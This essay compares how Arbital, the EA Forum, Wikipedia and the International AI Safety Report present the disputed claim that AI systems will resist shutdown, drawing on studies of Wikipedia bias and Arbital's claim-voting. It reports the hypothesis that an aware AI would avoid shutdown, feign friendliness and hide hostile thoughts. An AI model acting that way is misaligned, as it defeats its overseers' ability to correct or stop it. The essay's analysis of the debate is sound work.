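The page uses "by default" in two senses. Yudkowsky first uses it to describe most possible agents, and says he isn't predicting what any particular laboratory will build. Later he writes that once an AI understands its situation, we should by default expect it to avoid being shut down, pretend to be friendly and hide hostile thoughts. A skeptic could accept that 90 percent of possible goals favor staying on and still reject that expectation, because developers don't choose goals at random from a list of short programs. Yudkowsky acknowledges that developers might deliberately build exceptions, but he doesn't name anyone who expects them to succeed.

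The page is also old. According to Arbital, machine learning "as of 2016" didn't seem advanced enough for the predicted behavior to appear. Readers can't tell from this whether anyone has looked for that behavior since.

The Alignment Forum's *Instrumental convergence* page now uses the same text, so a site that users can edit presents one author's account of this topic. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* is closer to what forum editing would produce. The first of its two sentences calls convergence a "hypothesised overlap" in the goals of advanced AI systems, and the second lists self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition as goals that people commonly expect "all intelligent agents" to share.

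That "all" is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, even though the page sounds more neutral. An older revision in the EA Forum's edit history called the overlap "alleged" and gave as a reason that no agent can achieve a future goal without surviving until then. Someone has since removed that reason. The page still links to Bostrom's 2012 paper and a 2013 essay by Yudkowsky, but it no longer contains an argument for readers to evaluate.

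For years, Wikipedia's article on instrumental convergence has opened by calling it a hypothetical tendency, much as the EA Forum does. AISafety.info has introduced newcomers to the wider worry with the conditional claim that AI systems could cause disasters if their goals don't line up with human values. Someone who thinks an AI would readily accept being shut down could agree with that claim.

The International AI Safety Report presents disagreement by dividing experts into groups. Its January 2025 edition reports that some experts consider it implausible that humans will lose control of AI, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is useful to a government official who has heard from only one group. But the summary doesn't include the size of each group, and three clauses of similar length could suggest that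 the field splits evenly.

| Page | Whose view it presents | Space for critics | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | The author's, with credit to earlier writers | Many caveats, but no named critic | 2016 |
| EA Forum | Nobody's in particular | None in the text | Mostly papers and essays from 2012 and 2013, though a user edited the page in 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | Unnamed groups of experts | About as much as supporters get | Up to December 2025 in the latest edition |

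### Whether opponents write better pages together

One argument for a single shared text is that opponents who have to agree on it will correct each other. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) tested something close to this on about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science.

Shi and colleagues gave each editor a political score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how much text the editor had contributed to articles on American liberalism and American conservatism. An article's polarization was the variance of its editors' scores, which is 0 if all the editors have the same score and 1 if half of them are at each extreme. The scores are a rough guide to editors' politics. Shi and colleagues surveyed 500 editors and received 118 replies. Among the 28 replies usable for the comparison, the correlation between score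 and party identification was only 0.35.

Software then graded the articles on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale. After adjusting for article length, the number and experience of the editors, and other factors, Shi and colleagues found that more polarized groups had produced better articles. One additional unit of polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for articles on politics and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

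The figure of 19 sounds more impressive than it is, because a full unit is the difference between complete agreement and the greatest possible division. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the model used the variance without rescaling it, as the description suggests, a more realistic increase of 0.1 would have this effect on a political article:

change in the odds of a higher grade = 19^0.1 ≈ 1.34

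A 34 percent increase in the odds is still worth having, and there is a plausible explanation for it in the discussions behind the articles. The most polarized third of groups covered a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarized third, but their vocabulary was about 23 percent more varied. Polarized groups also argued at greater length, cited Wikipedia's policies more often and had fewer hostile outbursts.

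However, people chose which articles to edit, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. The software also graded articles by features of their text, and an article can be thorough and well organized without being fair.

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, measured fairness more directly by comparing 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics. Each pair had one article from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, both taken on the same day in June 2012. Their measure relies on phrases that Democrats and Republicans in Congress use at different rates, as Wikipedia's *Ideological bias on Wikipedia* explains. An article's slant is negative if its phrases are more typical of Democrats and positive if they are more typical of Republicans. Its bias is the size of that slant, regardless of direction. Two articles with slants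 of −0.2 and +0.2 therefore have an average slant of 0 and an average bias of 0.2.

Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward the Democrats than Britannica's did and were also more biased. *Harvard Business School Working Paper Looks at Bias in Wikipedia*, a blogger's repost of a summary of an earlier working paper, put the difference at 11 percent for articles on corporations, 9 percent for government and 4 percent for immigration. But Wikipedia's articles were longer, and the bias per word was almost the same. The gap also shrank with more revisions and was negligible among heavily revised articles.

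Greenstein and Zhu compared articles at a single date, so they didn't track whether individual pages became more balanced. Their earlier study, from 2012, found that revision hardly changed an article's slant. Wikipedia as a whole became more balanced mostly because people added new articles that leaned the other way. An alignment wiki with only one page on shutdown couldn't become balanced this way, because it would have no second page to offset the first.

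### Why political slant is a poor guide to alignment

Greenstein and Zhu could measure slant because members of Congress belong to parties and leave a large record of speeches. Alignment researchers have no equivalent. Optimists and pessimists about whether AI systems will resist shutdown use the same vocabulary but disagree about probabilities, so a program that counted phrases would probably give "will resist" and "is unlikely to resist" similar scores.

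Researchers' views also don't fall on a single scale from optimism to pessimism. Christiano was less confident than Yudkowsky in the orthogonality thesis, but he told Yudkowsky that if the thesis failed, the consequences would probably be bad, and that he might in some sense be the more pessimistic of the two about controlling AI. He was hopeful because he had faith in humanity and in AI researchers. An editor who gave one paragraph to optimists and one to pessimists would have no clear place for him.

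The number of editors also matters. Shi and colleagues found that the average political score of an article's editors moved toward the center as more people edited it. A specialized alignment page might have three editors, so adding one more could change the balance completely. General readers can often recognize political slant, but hardly anyone outside the field would notice that a page on corrigibility had left out the best objection.

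In the study of polarized groups, the most divided editors argued about a few central points and relied on shared rules when they did. An alignment wiki could invite two known opponents to work on one paragraph. This might help more than recruiting twenty people who agree, though nobody seems to have tested it.

### When LessWrong's users edit Wikipedia

When LessWrong users edited Wikipedia, the resulting disputes were mostly about sources and competence rather than how dangerous AI is. One was over preprints in the mechanistic interpretability article.

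A second case concerned articles on decision theory, the study of rational choice. Closed Limelike Curves, in *Closed Limelike Curves's Shortform*, urged LessWrong's users to improve these articles and set up a chat group to discuss the edits. The post argued that the articles were in a terrible state and had far more readers than anything on LessWrong, so a little work could do a lot of good.

The commenter SCP appreciated the intention but found several new errors while skimming some of the articles. SCP thought experts would spot them easily but casual readers might not, and worried that the campaign had already caused "accidental vandalism of the epistemic commons". SCP couldn't be sure which errors came from LessWrong's users, and asked whoever had made the edits to take more care.

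Both sides had a point, since the articles needed work and enthusiasm did not make up for not knowing the subject. On a contested claim, a confident group can mistake its favorite position for the settled one, and its members are unlikely to catch the mistake in each other's edits. SCP caught these errors because the organizer had announced the campaign on a forum that specialists read. If the group had edited Wikipedia without announcing it, the errors would have stayed until an expert came across the articles.

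### Voting on a claim instead of settling it

Arbital later let readers show disagreement without anyone having to write a text that everyone could accept. As Andreev explains, a claim was a page stating a single proposition, and readers could give it a probability or record how strongly they agreed with it. Bloggers could include the claim in their posts, so that readers of different posts would vote in the same place.

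The two kinds of vote suited different statements. In Andreev's examples, "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer" gets a probability because it is true or false, while "Countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin" gets a degree of agreement. Readers could hover over a cluster of votes to see who had cast them. People used the feature for both serious and less serious questions, and the index in Arbital's *By Likes* includes the claim that an off-Earth colony would protect us from AI about as well as a warm scarf.

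Suppose four researchers vote on the shutdown claim and give it 95, 90, 60 and 15 percent. They don't have to negotiate over words like "many" and "some". The average, 65 percent, gives a reader very little information, but the individual votes show that two people are nearly certain and one thinks the claim is probably false. If the 15 percent vote is from someone who runs shutdown tests for a living, the reader may want to find out why it is so low.

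Votes are only informative if everyone is voting on the same claim. When Christiano objected to the 99 percent votes on orthogonality, Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't chosen that figure lightly and wondered whether they meant the same thing. Yudkowsky counted the thesis as true if an AI with an arbitrary goal could be, say, 95 percent as efficient a thinker as any other. Christiano had assumed it required the gap to shrink toward zero as the systems became more sophisticated. They still disagreed under Yudkowsky's definition, but by less, since Christiano was willing to call the thesis "very likely" if the required efficiency was only 50 percent.

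Claims are hard to word precisely. One claim on Arbital was that claims are significantly more useful when they are specific, and a note defined "significantly" as at least 30 percent more valuable to people sharing models. A reader replied that this didn't make much sense. The author had partly been testing how hard it is to make a claim unambiguous, and admitted not doing it very well.

It would help to split the shutdown claim into separate questions, such as whether most possible goals favor staying on, whether an AI trained with current methods would resist shutdown if nobody trained it not to, and whether developers will solve the problem in time. Many people who disagree about the original claim might agree on the first question, and the votes would show which questions divide them.

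### Whether the votes only show who turned up

A critic could object that the votes describe whoever happened to visit the page. This is a serious problem, and more votes don't fix it. Suppose half of a field gives the shutdown claim 90 percent and the other half gives it 30 percent, so the true average is 60. If the first half is four times as likely to vote, perhaps because worried people spend more time on the site, the page will show:

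average vote = (4 × 90 + 1 × 30) / 5 = 78 percent

The result is 78 whether 50 people vote or 5,000. Christiano was surprised by the other voters' confidence. This would make sense if the site's early users mostly shared its founder's views, but five or six confident people could also have given him that impression by chance.

Votes can also influence each other. One proposal on Arbital was to hide existing votes until a reader had voted, so that the first few wouldn't anchor the rest. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* recommends hiding comment scores for the first hour, and cites a randomized experiment from 2013 as evidence that early votes affect later ones. Hiding the numbers would make the votes more independent, but the voters would still be the same self-selected group.

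A site could reduce the selection problem by inviting a fixed list of people to vote and publishing the names of those who declined. Someone would then have to choose the experts, although readers could criticize a published list. An ordinary paragraph also depends on who took part, but named votes make this much easier to see. The votes are a poor estimate of what the field believes, but a good way to find particular people who disagree.

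The bigger practical problem was the effort that claims required. Andreev thought that a person with 15 minutes to spare would usually rather use Facebook than create claims and link them to a blog post. LessWrong brought claims back when it imported Arbital. It had previously had a nearly identical feature that relied on software from Ought, a research organization. When Ought withdrew the software, LessWrong kept the old predictions, but nobody could add to them. A poll is harder to preserve than a page of text because it needs both working software and people who return to update their votes.

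### One balanced account or several committed ones

The designs differ most on whether one balanced account serves readers better than several accounts side by side, each taking a position. Wikipedia and the International AI Safety Report favor the single balanced account. Lenses, as some LessWrong users understand them, and the signed entries in Branwen's proposal favor several accounts that take positions.

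A balanced account suits someone who will read only one page, as most people who look something up probably do. A student who reads only Yudkowsky's page on instrumental convergence sees a strong argument and no objections. A rival's page in the next tab helps only if the student opens it. Side-by-side accounts can also make a fringe view look equal to a common one.

Supporters of committed accounts can answer that a balanced summary often removes what a reader needs to judge a claim. The EA Forum's page is shorter and more cautious than Yudkowsky's, but it leaves out the argument, so a reader can't look for a weak step. Committed accounts would also let a skeptic about shutdown explain why developers might succeed, instead of relying on Yudkowsky to do it.

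Balance is also hard to achieve because the order of the arguments may matter. A reader of the blog of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, commented on a survey in which adding counterarguments seemed to reverse an argument's effect on respondents. The reader suspected that much of this change came from the mere presence of a counterargument, and suggested following each one with a response. But the response might then have the same advantage, and the editor would still have to decide which side comes last.

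Andreev's favorite example of a well-summarized debate combined the two approaches. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, mediated a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano and then wrote it up. Each of them could state his own position, Taylor worked out where they actually disagreed, and readers had only one text to read. Andreev mentioned it because it was so unusual. It required three specialists, two of whom had to be willing to spend time explaining themselves to someone they thought was wrong.

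A reader who wants to know whether experts agree that AI will resist shutdown needs a short, balanced answer with names and dates, while one deciding whether to believe the claim needs the full arguments, preferably from people whose reputations are at stake. A site can offer both, but it can present the full arguments only if skeptics are willing to write. On Arbital, the best-known objection to the orthogonality page appeared only in the comments.
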